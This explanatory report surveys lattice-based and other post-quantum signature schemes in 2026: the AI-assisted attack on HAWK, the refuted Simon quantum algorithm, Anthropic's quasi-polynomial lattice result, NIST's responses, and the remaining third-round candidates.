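According to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026), LWE protects ML-DSA's secret key, but resistance to forgery depends on assuming that SelfTargetMSIS, a variant of the short integer solution problem (SIS), is hard. In SIS, the attacker is given some values and must find small whole numbers, not all zero, to multiply them by so that the results add up to a multiple of the modulus. For the values 5, 7 and 11 with the modulus 17, the multipliers 2, 1 and 0 work because 2·5 + 1·7 + 0·11 = 17. SelfTargetMSIS also ties the equation to a hash of the message.

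FN-DSA relies on the NTRU problem. The signer picks two secret polynomials f and g with small coefficients, divides g by f modulo a fixed number, and publishes the quotient. An attacker has to find polynomials with small coefficients that give the same quotient.

| | Main assumption | Public key |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM | Module-LWE | Noisy products of the secret with known polynomials |
| ML-DSA | Module-LWE for keys, SelfTargetMSIS for forgery | Noisy products of the secret with known polynomials |
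| FN-DSA | NTRU | Quotient of two small secret polynomials |
| HAWK | Module-LIP for keys, omSVP for forgery | Gram matrix of the secret basis |

"Module" means the same for ML-KEM and ML-DSA as for HAWK: the entries of their vectors and matrices are polynomials.

### Why the attack does not transfer to Falcon

Falcon is the chosen scheme most similar to HAWK. In both schemes, the secret key consists of four polynomials f, g, F and G, which form a secret basis with determinant fG − gF. This determinant is 12,289 in Falcon and 1 in HAWK.

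A toy Falcon key can use 17 in place of 12,289, with f = 3 and g = 2. The public key is then 12, because 12·3 = 36 leaves a remainder of 2 after division by 17. Anyone can use it to construct the lattice of all points (x, y) for which y and 12x leave the same remainder. An obvious basis is (1, 12) and (0, 17), whose vectors are long and point in nearly the same direction. The signer knows a much better basis with shorter vectors, (3, 2) and (−4, 3), whose determinant is 3·3 − 2·(−4) = 17.

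A Falcon attacker therefore knows where the lattice lies and needs to find a short basis for it. A HAWK attacker knows that the lattice is the whole-number grid, which has a short perpendicular basis, but does not know how the grid is oriented relative to the public key.

Straznickas and Weis state that the construction behind their attack relies on HAWK's secret basis having determinant 1 and on its public key being the Gram matrix of that basis. Falcon has neither property. In the toy example, the signer does not publish the Gram matrix of the secret basis, with entries 13, −6, −6 and 25. Anyone can compute the Gram matrix of the obvious basis, with entries 145, 204, 204 and 289, but it only gives the lengths of two public vectors and the angle between them. ML-KEM and ML-DSA do not publish the Gram matrix of a secret basis either.

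The attack did not make the shortest vector problem itself easier. If it had, it could have weakened the other schemes indirectly, because the security estimates for all lattice schemes depend on how much computation it takes to solve that problem in a given dimension. Straznickas and Weis found a smaller lattice for the attacker to search, then used the usual estimates of how much computation that search takes. The estimates for ML-KEM, ML-DSA and Falcon therefore did not change.

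### The unfinished Falcon standard

FN-DSA (Falcon) is to become Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 206, but NIST had not finalized it by the end of November 2026. In late July, Matthew Green of Cryptography Engineering described Falcon as "being standardized". On 30 November, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), listed only ML-KEM and ML-DSA as NIST's current standards based on structured lattices. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026) describes CIRG as a newly formed panel of 21 experts.

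The draft was already awaiting approval ten months before the HAWK attack became public, so the attack did not cause the original delay.

### Is the structure itself a risk?

This attack may not transfer to the standardized lattice schemes, but they save space in the same way as HAWK. Ryan notes that they use number systems in which Xⁿ = −1, with n equal to 256, 512 or 1,024. Falcon uses 512 and 1,024, as do the two working versions of HAWK. All of these systems have the sign change, from X to −X, that gave Anthropic's model the automorphism it was missing. The same structure that makes keys compact may also give attackers symmetries that researchers have not yet found a way to exploit.

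HAWK's history offers some support for this. Ryan notes that the most practical attacks on the standardized schemes essentially ignore the lattices' structure, on the assumption that structured lattices are as hard to break as generic ones. The best attack on HAWK before July 2026 did the same. For HAWK, the assumption held for three and a half years and then failed.

Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer and longtime critic of structured lattices, had criticized the theory behind them a month earlier on the cr.yp.to blog (2026). His post concerns ideal lattices, the most structured kind, which need only one polynomial where a module lattice needs several. In 2012, Vadim Lyubashevsky, Chris Peikert and Oded Regev published a proof that ring-LWE, the one-polynomial version of learning with errors, is hard if certain problems on ideal lattices are hard in the worst case. Bernstein argues that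 attacks have since weakened ideal lattices so much that no expert would recommend relying on them as a foundation. If he is right, the proof gives little assurance that ring-LWE is hard.

Losing that reassurance does not mean the schemes are broken. The 2012 theorem shows that ring-LWE is hard if the ideal-lattice problems are hard, but it does not show that ring-LWE is easy if they are easy. ML-KEM and ML-DSA also use modules with several polynomials, so they differ somewhat from the case that Bernstein considers most damaged. That difference does not guarantee security, because HAWK, with its two-by-two matrix, also differed from that case.

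The usual reply is that HAWK's assumption was much newer. Regev introduced LWE in 2005 and NTRU dates from the 1990s, while HAWK appeared in 2022. Two months before the attack, NIST still called HAWK's assumptions relatively novel. HAWK also published an unusually informative public key, and the attack needed that information as well as the symmetry. On this view, HAWK failed because its designers combined familiar structure with a problem that few people had tried to solve.

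That explains what happened to HAWK well, but it only partly answers the worry about the schemes NIST has already chosen. Green thinks too few people have analyzed the problems behind public-key cryptography, even RSA, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain, especially in code-based and lattice-based cryptography. If Green is right, the extra years of study make a similar unexpected attack on LWE or NTRU less likely but don't rule one out. Within four months, two more results appeared, one of which turned out to be wrong.

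### August 2026: a claim that failed

On 3 August, five days after HAWK's withdrawal, *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* (Simon, 2026) appeared on the Cryptology ePrint Archive. It claimed a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely connected to lattices, which would have been much worse news for lattice cryptography than the attack on HAWK. Daniel Simon works at Amazon Web Services and is known for a 1994 quantum algorithm that helped inspire Shor's, so cryptographers took the claim seriously.

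The dihedral coset problem is to find a hidden shift s from many quantum samples. Each sample combines two numbers, x and x + s, in a single quantum state, with the same s but a new random x each time. Measuring a sample directly gives only one of the two numbers, which is random and reveals nothing about s, so the solver has to process many samples together before measuring them. The best known quantum algorithms take subexponential time, which is faster than exponential but still too slow for large instances.

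*Rigorous Statements and Proofs of the Lemmas in Simon's Algorithm* (2026) explains the connection to lattices. Regev showed that a polynomial-time solution would give a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for the unique shortest vector problem, in which one vector is much shorter than the rest. Brakerski, Kirshanova and colleagues later extended the connection to LWE. Most but not all of the samples Regev's method produces are correct, as *Beyond LWE* (2026) points out, so a useful algorithm has to tolerate some faulty ones, which Simon claimed the new algorithm could do.

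The claim did not depend on polynomial structure. *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm* notes that it applied most directly to plain LWE, the basis of FrodoKEM, a key-agreement scheme that some authorities recommend because it avoids such structure. The article also cites a paper by Weiqiang Wen and Jinwei Zheng, accepted to CRYPTO 2026, that links module-LWE to a version of the dihedral problem. That link made the claim relevant to ML-KEM and ML-DSA, though nobody had worked out whether it would lead to an attack at their key sizes. No published result connected the claim to NTRU, the basis of Falcon, so it did not extend to Falcon.

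Other researchers soon found gaps in the proof. Daniel Apon wrote on 10 August that one of its lemmas was "clearly false" and that he could see no repair. The algorithm could still have worked for a reason Simon had failed to prove, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) ruled this out on 15 August in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP*. They proved that the algorithm discards too much of the information in its samples to guess even the last binary digit of s noticeably better than chance. They also released code that lets a computer check their proof.

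Simon responded to the refutation in a note on 7 October and posted a revised paper the next day, but Gupte and colleagues have not withdrawn their result. Simon's paper therefore provides no evidence against lattice schemes. A similar claim by Yilei Chen in 2024 also failed under scrutiny. Simon's paper does show that removing the polynomial structure would not protect against every conceivable attack, since the unstructured schemes would have been the most directly exposed if Simon had been right.

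### November 2026: a result about structure

On 30 November, Anthropic published a result directly relevant to the worry about structure. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found a theoretical quantum attack on the mathematics behind post-quantum standards. The main paper gives a quasi-polynomial-time quantum algorithm for certain problems on module lattices, including some versions of ring-LWE and module-LWE. Three other papers support the security of other lattice systems.

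Quasi-polynomial time lies between polynomial and exponential time. One example is n raised to the power log₂ n. The table compares it with 2ⁿ:

| n | Quasi-polynomial example | Exponential example |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 | 2^256 |
| 1,024 | 2^100 | 2^1,024 |
| 1,048,576 | 2^400 | 2^1,048,576 |

The table only illustrates how fast the two amounts of computation grow. The real algorithm needs vastly more computation at the sizes people use. CIRG estimates that, even under assumptions that favor the attacker, it would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. The benchmark for NIST's lowest security level is an attack of about 2^143 ordinary gates. CIRG calls the scale of the new attack "galactic" and notes that the best previous attacks need much less computation, though they are also far from practical.

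The rank of the module, or the number of polynomial components, explains part of the gap. According to CIRG, the running time is quasi-polynomial only while the rank stays fixed and the polynomials get longer. ML-KEM and ML-DSA instead keep the polynomials at 256 coefficients and add components to reach higher security levels. ML-KEM, for example, has rank 2, 3 or 4 depending on the version. The computation the algorithm needs rises steeply with the rank.

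This distinction changed how at least one expert described the result. Before the paper came out, the quantum computing researcher Scott Aaronson had learned its title and main claim. He wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that if the claim was correct, ring-LWE and module-LWE "can no longer be considered quantumly hard", though he added that the algorithm seemed impractical. In an update after publication, which Tsai quotes in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (2026), Aaronson called the dependence on rank the most important new information and said that the effect on encryption might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce that dependence.

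Aaronson's first judgment and CIRG's estimate are compatible. Theorists judge a problem's hardness by how quickly the computation needed to solve it grows as the problem gets larger without limit, and by that standard the case that the structured problems resist quantum computers is now a good deal weaker. Users need to know how much computation an attack takes at one particular size, and the new algorithm does not reduce that amount for any standardized key.

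The HAWK attack had almost the opposite effect from the November algorithm. Its running time was still exponential, so it was less damaging in theory, but it immediately reduced the computation needed to break the keys intended for use. It also ran on ordinary computers, while the November algorithm needs a large quantum computer that nobody has built.

Even so, the November result is the stronger evidence that structure is a risk for the standards. CIRG states that the improvement comes from exploiting the kind of algebraic structure that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and some of its other findings strengthen the theory behind them. Specialists had studied structured LWE, the target this time, for far longer than HAWK's module-LIP, so the novelty of HAWK's assumption can no longer explain every success against structured lattices.

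The evidence about attacks by ordinary computers is more reassuring. Anthropic told CIRG that it had found no improvement in such attacks on any mainstream lattice system, structured or not. CIRG separately mentions some slightly subexponential attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's recent work in complexity theory. Smart derives such attacks with ChatGPT's help in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (2026), but presents them for mathematical review and does not claim a practical attack.

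### How the experts and NIST responded

Anthropic shared the findings with several CIRG members on 16 November, two weeks before publication. The group concluded that ML-KEM and ML-DSA remain unbroken. It thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, but could not say whether they would reduce the resources needed to break the standards. Its estimate of those resources already reflects some effort to optimize the attack, partly with the help of AI models.

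Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. Newsroom America reports that the company still considered both standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available and called the result a limited signal that someone might find weaknesses in the future.

Ryan included FN-DSA in his assessment because it too uses low-rank module lattices. He concluded that the attack breaks none of the three schemes, but that cryptographers should reassess the strength of the schemes' keys. He advised organizations already using the schemes to do nothing for now, because rushed changes to keys or algorithms could introduce mistakes more dangerous than the attack.

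On 3 December, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident in the security of our post-quantum cryptography standards". It urged organizations to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, starting with critical and high-risk systems. It also wanted cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections as AI tools for analysis improve. NIST issued its statement three days after publication, but Ryan had expected it to take weeks or months to establish what the result means for the standards, so NIST will probably say more.

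The day before, US security agencies had warned about other, unpublished AI discoveries that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, and that the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to move to quantum-resistant encryption faster.

CIRG likewise recommends continuing the transition, because a quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography with far fewer resources than the new attack requires. It advises users of ML-KEM and ML-DSA to choose the highest security level their application can support. It also encourages them to combine schemes based on different mathematics, so that an attacker would have to break all of them, and to design systems that let them replace a scheme quickly.

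CIRG's strongest recommendation to NIST and other standards bodies is to prioritize additional public-key schemes with diverse designs, "even at some cost in efficiency". HAWK would have added little diversity because it is another structured-lattice scheme.

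## Which signature candidates remain, and what was lost with HAWK?

Eight candidates remain in the third round, and none uses lattices. UOV, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA are multivariate schemes, which rely on systems of quadratic equations in many variables. FAEST, MQOM and SDitH turn a proof that the signer knows a secret into a signature. SQIsign relies on maps between elliptic curves.

The table compares versions at the lowest security level, with HAWK-512 and FN-DSA (Falcon) for reference. Signing and verification times are relative to those of ML-DSA-44, which are each set to 1. The current sizes for SQIsign come from *SQIsign* (Aardal, Adj and colleagues, 2026), and those for MAYO2 come from Beullens, Campos and colleagues. The other figures come from a June 2026 review by the internet company Cloudflare, which used second-round data.

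| | Family | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signing time | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UOV-Is | Multivariate | 66,576 | 96 | 0.3 | 2.4 |
| UOV-Ip | Multivariate | 43,576 | 128 | 0.3 | 2 |
| QR-UOV | Multivariate | 24,225 | 200 | 9.3 | 20 |
| MAYO1 | Multivariate | 1,420 | 454 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| MAYO2 | Multivariate | 2,928 | 239 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| SNOVA | Multivariate | 1,016 | 248 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
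| FAEST | Proof of knowledge | 32 | 5,060 | 4.2 | 9 |
| MQOM | Proof of knowledge | 60 | 3,280 | 8 | 20 |
| SDitH | Proof of knowledge | 70 | 4,484 | 15 | 40 |
| SQIsign | Isogeny | 83 | 200 | 300 | 50 |
| HAWK-512 (withdrawn) | Lattice | 1,024 | 555 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| FN-DSA-512 | Lattice | 897 | 666 | 3 | 0.7 |

Some of the running times in the table are already out of date. The third-round version of SQIsign signs somewhat faster than listed but takes 1.5 to 2 times as long to verify. MAYO1 has grown by about 2 percent.

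### Oil and vinegar

A multivariate public key is a list of quadratic polynomials, and a signature is an input that makes their values equal the hash of the message. Finding such an input is hard in general, but the signer can do it because they know the polynomials' hidden structure, called oil and vinegar.

A toy version works with remainders after division by 7. The signer's secret expression is v² + 3vo, where v is the vinegar variable and o is the oil variable. To sign a hash of 5, the signer picks a vinegar value, say v = 2, which leaves 4 + 6o = 5. This equation is linear because the secret expression has no o² term. The solution is o = 6, since 4 + 36 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 5.

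Before publishing the expression, the signer mixes the variables by setting v = x + 2y and o = x + y. The public version is then 4x² + 6xy + 3y², and neither of its variables is recognizably oil. The signature becomes x = 3, y = 3, and the verifier checks that 36 + 54 + 27 = 117 leaves a remainder of 5. A forger could try all 49 pairs here, but forging a UOV-Ip signature requires satisfying 44 equations at once.

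UOV, which dates from the 1990s, has small signatures but large keys. The signer can generate most of the coefficients from a short seed, but a UOV-Ip key must still store 990 one-byte numbers for each of its 44 equations, or 43,560 bytes. MAYO2 has 64 equations but only 13 oil variables, so its key stores only 91 half-byte numbers per equation. Thirteen unknowns are too few to solve 64 equations, so the signer combines five linked copies of the system to get 65, a step called whipping. The signature must cover all five copies, which makes it longer.

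QR-UOV compresses the key by building its matrices from polynomials, much as HAWK did. SNOVA combines a form of whipping with its own block structure. As with HAWK, the extra structure may help attackers. Cloudflare notes that the best known attacks on some versions of QR-UOV exploit its structure, and that several serious attacks have exploited SNOVA's structure. Nobody has found an attack on MAYO's whipping.

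### Attacks on the multivariate schemes

In IR 8610, NIST's May 2026 report, Moody and colleagues are most cautious about this family. Lars Ran published the wedge attack in 2025, which recovers the hidden oil structure with less computation in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0. *NIST Narrows the Field* (2026) summarizes NIST's findings that three of UOV's four parameter sets fell below their security targets, MAYO2 lost about 30 bits of security, and a version of the attack broke most of SNOVA's parameter sets. QR-UOV, which uses a different kind of number system, was unaffected.

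NIST kept all four because nobody had broken the basic UOV construction, each scheme still had unbroken versions, and no other family offers such short signatures with fast signing. But it expected them to take longer and was "unlikely to standardize them without a further round of evaluation", according to a passage John Preuß Mattsson quoted in the forum thread on NIST's announcement. NIST singled out SNOVA for a "concerning history of cryptanalysis" and said the design had not yet "reached a stable form".

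Wiggers's *History*, a change log for a website that compares the candidates, lists UOV-Ip at about 128 bits of security after an attack by Furue and Ikematsu (2026). That matches the figure people associate with NIST's lowest security level but falls short of NIST's benchmark for that level, 2^143 gates. UOV-Is, at about 159 bits, exceeds both figures.

In August, Ding, Guo and Yang (2026) argued in *On Memory Effects in PWXL variants* that such estimates leave out the work of accessing memory and so make the attacks look easier than they are. Ding and Yang belong to the UOV team. The three researchers consider three of the four parameter sets, including UOV-Ip, secure enough once memory access is counted, but they do not defend the existing set for the highest level. In case NIST is not convinced, they propose replacing UOV-Ip and the two higher-level sets with versions that only add vinegar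 variables, which keeps the compressed public key the same size.

SNOVA's position got worse over the summer. *Extending the Applicability of Algebraic Key Recovery Attacks* (Ikematsu and Furue, 2026) extended the wedge attack to cases it had not covered. It estimates that breaking one second-round SNOVA version, meant for the lowest security level, would take 2^103 gates, which matches an attack that other researchers published earlier in the year. *Revisiting the Wedge Attack on UOV problem* (Ding, Li and Tao, 2026) also applied the wedge attack to SNOVA and generalized it to every kind of number system, including the kind that protected QR-UOV and that SNOVA's team had proposed moving to. NIST noted that the proposed lowest-level version would have a shorter key and signature than Falcon. The SNOVA row in the table shows an older version that Wiggers marks with a warning.

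MAYO's team changed its parameters twice in quick succession. The wedge attack had reduced the work needed to break MAYO2 to 2^112 gates. Beullens and colleagues argue that this figure overstates the danger because the attack requires 2^49 sequential steps. Even a machine that performed each huge step in 0.02 milliseconds would need 357 years. They enlarged the scheme anyway, and the new MAYO2 has a signature 28 percent longer and a public key 40 percent smaller than the second-round version.

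Days before the submission deadline, Ran and Simon-Philipp Merz privately told the team about another key-recovery attack on public keys like UOV's, which applies more broadly than the wedge attack. The team responded by using 86 variables instead of the planned 82, which adds 10 bytes to each signature. It did not yet know the technical details, so the specification's security analysis leaves the attack out. Until Ran and Merz publish, nobody else can say how the attack affects UOV, QR-UOV or SNOVA. After hearing privately in August about improvements to collision attacks, the team also changed the verification equation to block those attacks.

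Cloudflare reports that QR-UOV is the only one of the four whose original parameters never had to change in response to an attack. In January 2026, the QR-UOV team found that a new equation-solving method did not beat the best known attacks on the main parameter sets (Orihara (2026), in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*). But QR-UOV is slow, and its keys are over 20 times the size of HAWK's.

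### Proofs of knowledge

FAEST, MQOM and SDitH all use a technique called multiparty computation in the head. The signer splits a secret into shares, simulates several parties that compute with one share each, and commits to the results. The signer then reveals enough of the simulation for a verifier to check it, but too little to expose the secret.

If the secret is 5 and the signer works with remainders after division by 17, the shares might be 4, 9 and 9, which add up to 22 and leave 5. A verifier who sees only the 4 and one 9 learns nothing about the secret, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 16. In the simplest version, a cheat has to fake one party's work and escapes detection if the verifier doesn't see that party's share. With three parties this happens one time in three, so the signer must repeat the process 81 times to bring the chance below 1 in 2^128. The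 real schemes are much more efficient, but their signatures are still thousands of bytes long.

The technique works with almost any hard problem, so the designers can choose a well-studied one:

- A FAEST public key is a known text and its AES encryption, and the secret is the AES key.
- MQOM uses quadratic equations like UOV's but chosen at random, with no hidden oil. The wedge attack has nothing to find in them.
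- SDitH uses syndrome decoding, in which the attacker has to pick a few columns from a large table so that they add up to a given target. Researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s.

According to Project Eleven's *Nine schemes advance to Round 3 of NIST's Additional Digital Signatures process* (2026), NIST has more confidence in the security of FAEST than in that of the other two candidates of this type, MQOM and SDitH. MQOM has the smallest combined key and signature of the three, but NIST thinks its security proofs still need work. NIST is also concerned that SDitH takes more computation than its rivals. All three designs are complex, and NIST wants outsiders to examine their proofs.

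Cryptographers disagree about who would use these schemes. In the February 2026 thread *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes*, Mattsson struggled to find a compelling use for them, since they perform between SLH-DSA and ML-DSA and he trusted them less than SLH-DSA. Bas Westerbaan replied that the proof technique in FAEST was "nothing short of a breakthrough", because it could also support anonymous credentials, which let people prove a fact about themselves without revealing who they are.

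### SQIsign after a new attack

SQIsign's public key is an elliptic curve. The secret is a full description of the ways that curve can be mapped to itself, called its endomorphism ring, and nobody knows a fast way to compute this from the curve alone. For each signature, the signer commits to a second curve, and the hash of the message determines a third. The signature describes a map from the second curve to the third, called an isogeny, which someone who knows the secret can find quickly.

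IR 8610 had paired SQIsign with HAWK because both rely on relatively novel assumptions. NIST also asked for more work on side channels, because SQIsign's signing time can leak information about the key. Many people distrust isogenies because SIKE, a key-agreement scheme that used them, was broken in 2022. Aardal and colleagues respond that SIKE relied on an easier version of the isogeny problem and that the attack on SIKE does not affect SQIsign.

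Within four months of NIST's report, new attacks had weakened both schemes in the pair. While the SQIsign team was drafting its third-round specification, one of its members, Benjamin Wesolowski, found a much better attack on the scheme. The number of steps depends on p, the prime number that defines the scheme's curves. For a 256-bit prime, earlier attacks took roughly the square root of p, or 2^128 steps. The new one takes roughly the cube root, or 2^85 steps, but it also needs about 2^85 units of memory. With 2^60 units, still far more than any existing machine has, it would take about 2^98 steps under the trade-off the team considers realistic.

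Making the prime 50% longer would have restored the old exponent even against an attacker with unlimited memory. The team called that an overreaction and chose primes of intermediate length, but it admits that the exact security of the new parameters is uncertain. The previous specification had described the best attacks as very stable, and Cloudflare had expressed a similar view in June.

Unlike HAWK, SQIsign could absorb the increase in size. Its key and signature together grew by a third, from 213 bytes to 283, and 16 of the extra bytes come from an unrelated redesign. The total is still less than a fifth of Falcon-512's, and SQIsign remains the smallest post-quantum signature scheme by a wide margin. HAWK had been about the same size as Falcon before its attack, so it had no room for a large increase.

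Larger primes would have slowed signing and key generation, but other improvements more than made up for this. In August, *Qlapoti+ and More* (Lai, 2026) reported further speed-ups. The team also removed floating-point arithmetic, but it still has no signing code that runs in constant time, the usual protection against timing leaks. Aardal and colleagues call the revisions "relatively minor by SQIsign standards", but NIST may disagree, since it had warned teams that significant changes could suggest immaturity.

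### What HAWK did better

HAWK had a small key, a short signature and very fast signing on simple hardware. No remaining candidate with a settled design offers all three. UOV signs almost as fast, but its smallest key in the table is more than 40 times as large as HAWK's. SQIsign is far more compact than HAWK, but signing takes about 1,100 times as many processor cycles, or 27.6 milliseconds on a desktop chip. That is acceptable for signing a software update once, but much less so for a server that has to sign for every visitor.

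Of the remaining candidates, MAYO1 comes closest to matching HAWK. Its public key and signature total 1,874 bytes, compared with 1,579 for HAWK-512, and it verifies three times as fast. Signing takes about eight times as long as with HAWK but only twice as long as with ML-DSA-44, and that is fast enough for most purposes. SNOVA would beat HAWK on total size if SNOVA's security held.

The clearest loss is for small devices that have to sign, such as smart cards. Thomas Pornin, one of HAWK's designers, argued in the February thread that HAWK's signing was much smaller, faster and simpler than FN-DSA's, and probably much easier to protect against power analysis. He thought verification was about the only practical advantage of FN-DSA. A chip with 4 kilobytes of memory could verify an FN-DSA-512 signature but not a HAWK one. Uri Blumenthal of MIT Lincoln Laboratory wanted NIST to standardize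 HAWK, perhaps to replace FN-DSA in practice.

FN-DSA can replace HAWK on devices that only verify signatures. Whether it can do so on devices that sign depends on their hardware. Cloudflare's figures imply that FN-DSA takes twelve times as long to sign as HAWK, while HAWK's designers had measured a factor of about four. By either figure, signing is fast on processors with floating-point hardware, but code that is safe on one processor may leak secrets on another. Emulating floating-point arithmetic in software is easier to get right but about 20 times slower.

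Rounding can also make a computer's answer for a + (b + c) differ slightly from its answer for (a + b) + c, so two correct FN-DSA programs may produce different signatures from the same inputs. This makes it hard to write the standard test cases that catch most programming mistakes. Without the scheme's randomness, two such signatures could even reveal part of the key. Recent fixed-point versions, which use only whole-number operations, are much faster than emulation, and Mattsson wants NIST to include one in the standard. If it does, FN-DSA will provide much of what people wanted from HAWK, though with a more complicated signing procedure.

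### How much did NIST lose?

HAWK's withdrawal removed almost no diversity from the candidates, because HAWK used structured lattices and NIST had mainly wanted alternatives to them. In February, Mattsson already didn't expect NIST to standardize HAWK, given that ML-DSA and FN-DSA also use lattices. Cloudflare thought standardization unlikely too, in a review written before Anthropic published its attack, and noted that HAWK had no version between the lowest and highest security levels. A user who wanted some extra security margin had to accept HAWK-1024's 3,661 bytes, while MAYO could provide 174 bits of security in about 2,150 bytes.

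The loss looks larger on performance. Project Eleven, which works on quantum-resistant security for blockchains, had named HAWK and SQIsign as the two candidates most directly useful there. Of the two, only SQIsign remains, and it is slow.

But the HAWK-512 row in the table overstates what NIST gave up, because after the attack HAWK would have needed roughly HAWK-1024's sizes to meet the lowest security level. MAYO1 is about half that size. The main loss is HAWK's simple signing procedure, which matters most to makers of small signing devices.

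HAWK would also have arrived too late for organizations planning their move to post-quantum cryptography. A US executive order of June 2026 set a 2031 deadline for that move, but Mattsson expected no final standards from this process until around 2030, and Cloudflare did not expect products with HAWK before 2034. These organizations cannot wait for the other eight candidates either.

### The timetable

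The third round should last until about mid-2028. NIST plans a conference in late spring or early summer 2027, probably in or near Gaithersburg, Maryland, for the teams to present their updates. Cloudflare forecasts that one of the proof-of-knowledge schemes could become the first new standard in 2030, if their designs are now stable. It expects a multivariate standard in 2031 at the earliest, with products from 2034, and doubts that SQIsign will be widely available before 2035. The summer's attacks give no reason to expect the multivariate schemes or SQIsign sooner.

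When NIST updated its third-round page on 13 October, it named no replacement for HAWK, gave no new schedule, and still introduced the list as "the 9 candidates".

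## How much does surviving years of expert review prove?

HAWK had been public for about three and a half years when Anthropic published its attack. Two other post-quantum schemes, Rainbow and SIKE, traced back more than a decade when researchers broke them in 2022, late in NIST's original competition.

### Rainbow and SIKE

Rainbow was a signature scheme that stacked oil-and-vinegar systems like UOV's in layers. Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed it in 2005, and by 2022 it was the only signature finalist in NIST's competition that did not use lattices. That February, Ward Beullens, who also designed MAYO, published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. His attack recovered a secret key for the smallest version from Rainbow's second-round submission in 53 hours on average. It also weakened the larger versions, but breaking them remained impractical.

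SIKE, a key-agreement scheme based on isogenies, grew out of a 2011 proposal by David Jao and Luca De Feo. NIST moved it into the fourth round in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that took an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic. Larger keys did not solve the problem, because the attack's running time grows only moderately with key size. Alagic and colleagues report that attempts to patch the scheme failed.

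| | Rainbow | SIKE | HAWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the design | 2005 | 2011 | 2022 |
| Stage reached | Third round, as a finalist | Fourth round | Third round of the additional-signatures process |
| Key recovered for | Smallest second-round version | Smallest version meant for use | Challenge version |
| Computing time | 53 hours on a laptop | About an hour on a laptop | Under four hours on a 96-core server |
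| Effect on larger versions | Weakened | Broken | Weakened |

HAWK was the least damaged of the three, since nobody has recovered a key for a version meant for use. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* likewise classes HAWK among designs with a smaller security margin than claimed, and SIKE among complete breaks.

In all three cases the more general problem outlived the scheme. UOV, the simpler design behind Rainbow, is still a candidate. SIKE had to publish extra information about its secret isogeny so that two parties could agree on a key, and the attack needed that information. SQIsign doesn't publish it. The attack on HAWK needed both an unusually informative public key and a symmetry of the number system that kept the key small. Each time, the weakness was in something the designers had added to a well-known problem to make the scheme work or run efficiently. Years of expert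 work on the general problem gave little evidence about whether the addition was secure.

### How many candidates fall

NIST's totals for the additional-signatures process show how many candidates advanced, not how many survived attack. Alagic and colleagues focus on why NIST kept 14 schemes and give no detailed reasons for dropping the others. The last column below counts only attacks that NIST's reports or the candidates' own teams have described, so it is a minimum.

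| Round | Candidates at the start | Dropped or withdrawn | Weakened by attacks, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2023–2024 | 40 | 25 | 2 |
| Second, 2024–2026 | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| Third, to October 2026 | 9 | 1 | 2 |

Of the 40 first-round entries, 25 left and two of the rest merged, leaving 14 schemes. The two attacked schemes counted in that round are SNOVA, which was attacked twice, and an entry that Alagic and colleagues mention only because it used the same compression technique as QR-UOV. The true number of attacked schemes is probably much higher, since the 25 entries left without a published explanation. The three attacked in the second round are UOV, MAYO and SNOVA, and the two in the third are HAWK and SQIsign.

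NIST's eliminations were a poor guide to which schemes researchers had broken. In May 2026 it dropped CROSS, LESS, Mirath, PERK and RYDE, none of them multivariate, and advanced all three schemes that the wedge attack had weakened. SNOVA advanced even though Hung Le had told the pqc-forum in February of an attack that lowered the security of 8 of its 11 parameter sets. NIST kept damaged schemes when their performance was unusual and the damage looked repairable.

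Older competitions give a better estimate. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) collects 183 candidates from the NIST competitions for AES, the SHA-3 hash function, lightweight encryption and the first post-quantum standards. It excludes every winner except AES. Practical attacks fast enough for its tests exist against 47 of the candidates, and all of those except SIKE left in the first or second round.

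By their figures, 29 of the candidates reached a final or a third round, and 154 did not. Practical attacks break at least 49 of the 154, or 32 percent. These are the 46 just mentioned and three more whose attacks were too slow for the benchmark's main list of broken schemes. Practical attacks also break two of the 29, SIKE and Rainbow, though Rainbow's attack was too slow for that list as well. That is 7 percent, and including the missing winners would lower it. Candidates that get far in a competition are clearly safer than those that don't, but the 7 percent reflects only the flaws that somebody has found, and anyone relying on a surviving scheme needs to know about the undiscovered ones.

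### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 30 percent of new designs have a serious flaw, and that expert review has a 70 percent chance of finding each one. These numbers are only for illustration, since nobody knows the real values. Out of 1,000 designs, 300 are flawed and review catches 210 of them. That leaves 90 flawed designs among the 790 that survive, so a design that survives review has about an 11 percent chance of being flawed.

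If review finds only 30 percent of flaws, the result is quite different:

| | Review finds 70% of flaws | Review finds 30% of flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed designs caught | 210 | 90 |
| Flawed survivors | 90 | 210 |
| Sound survivors | 700 | 700 |
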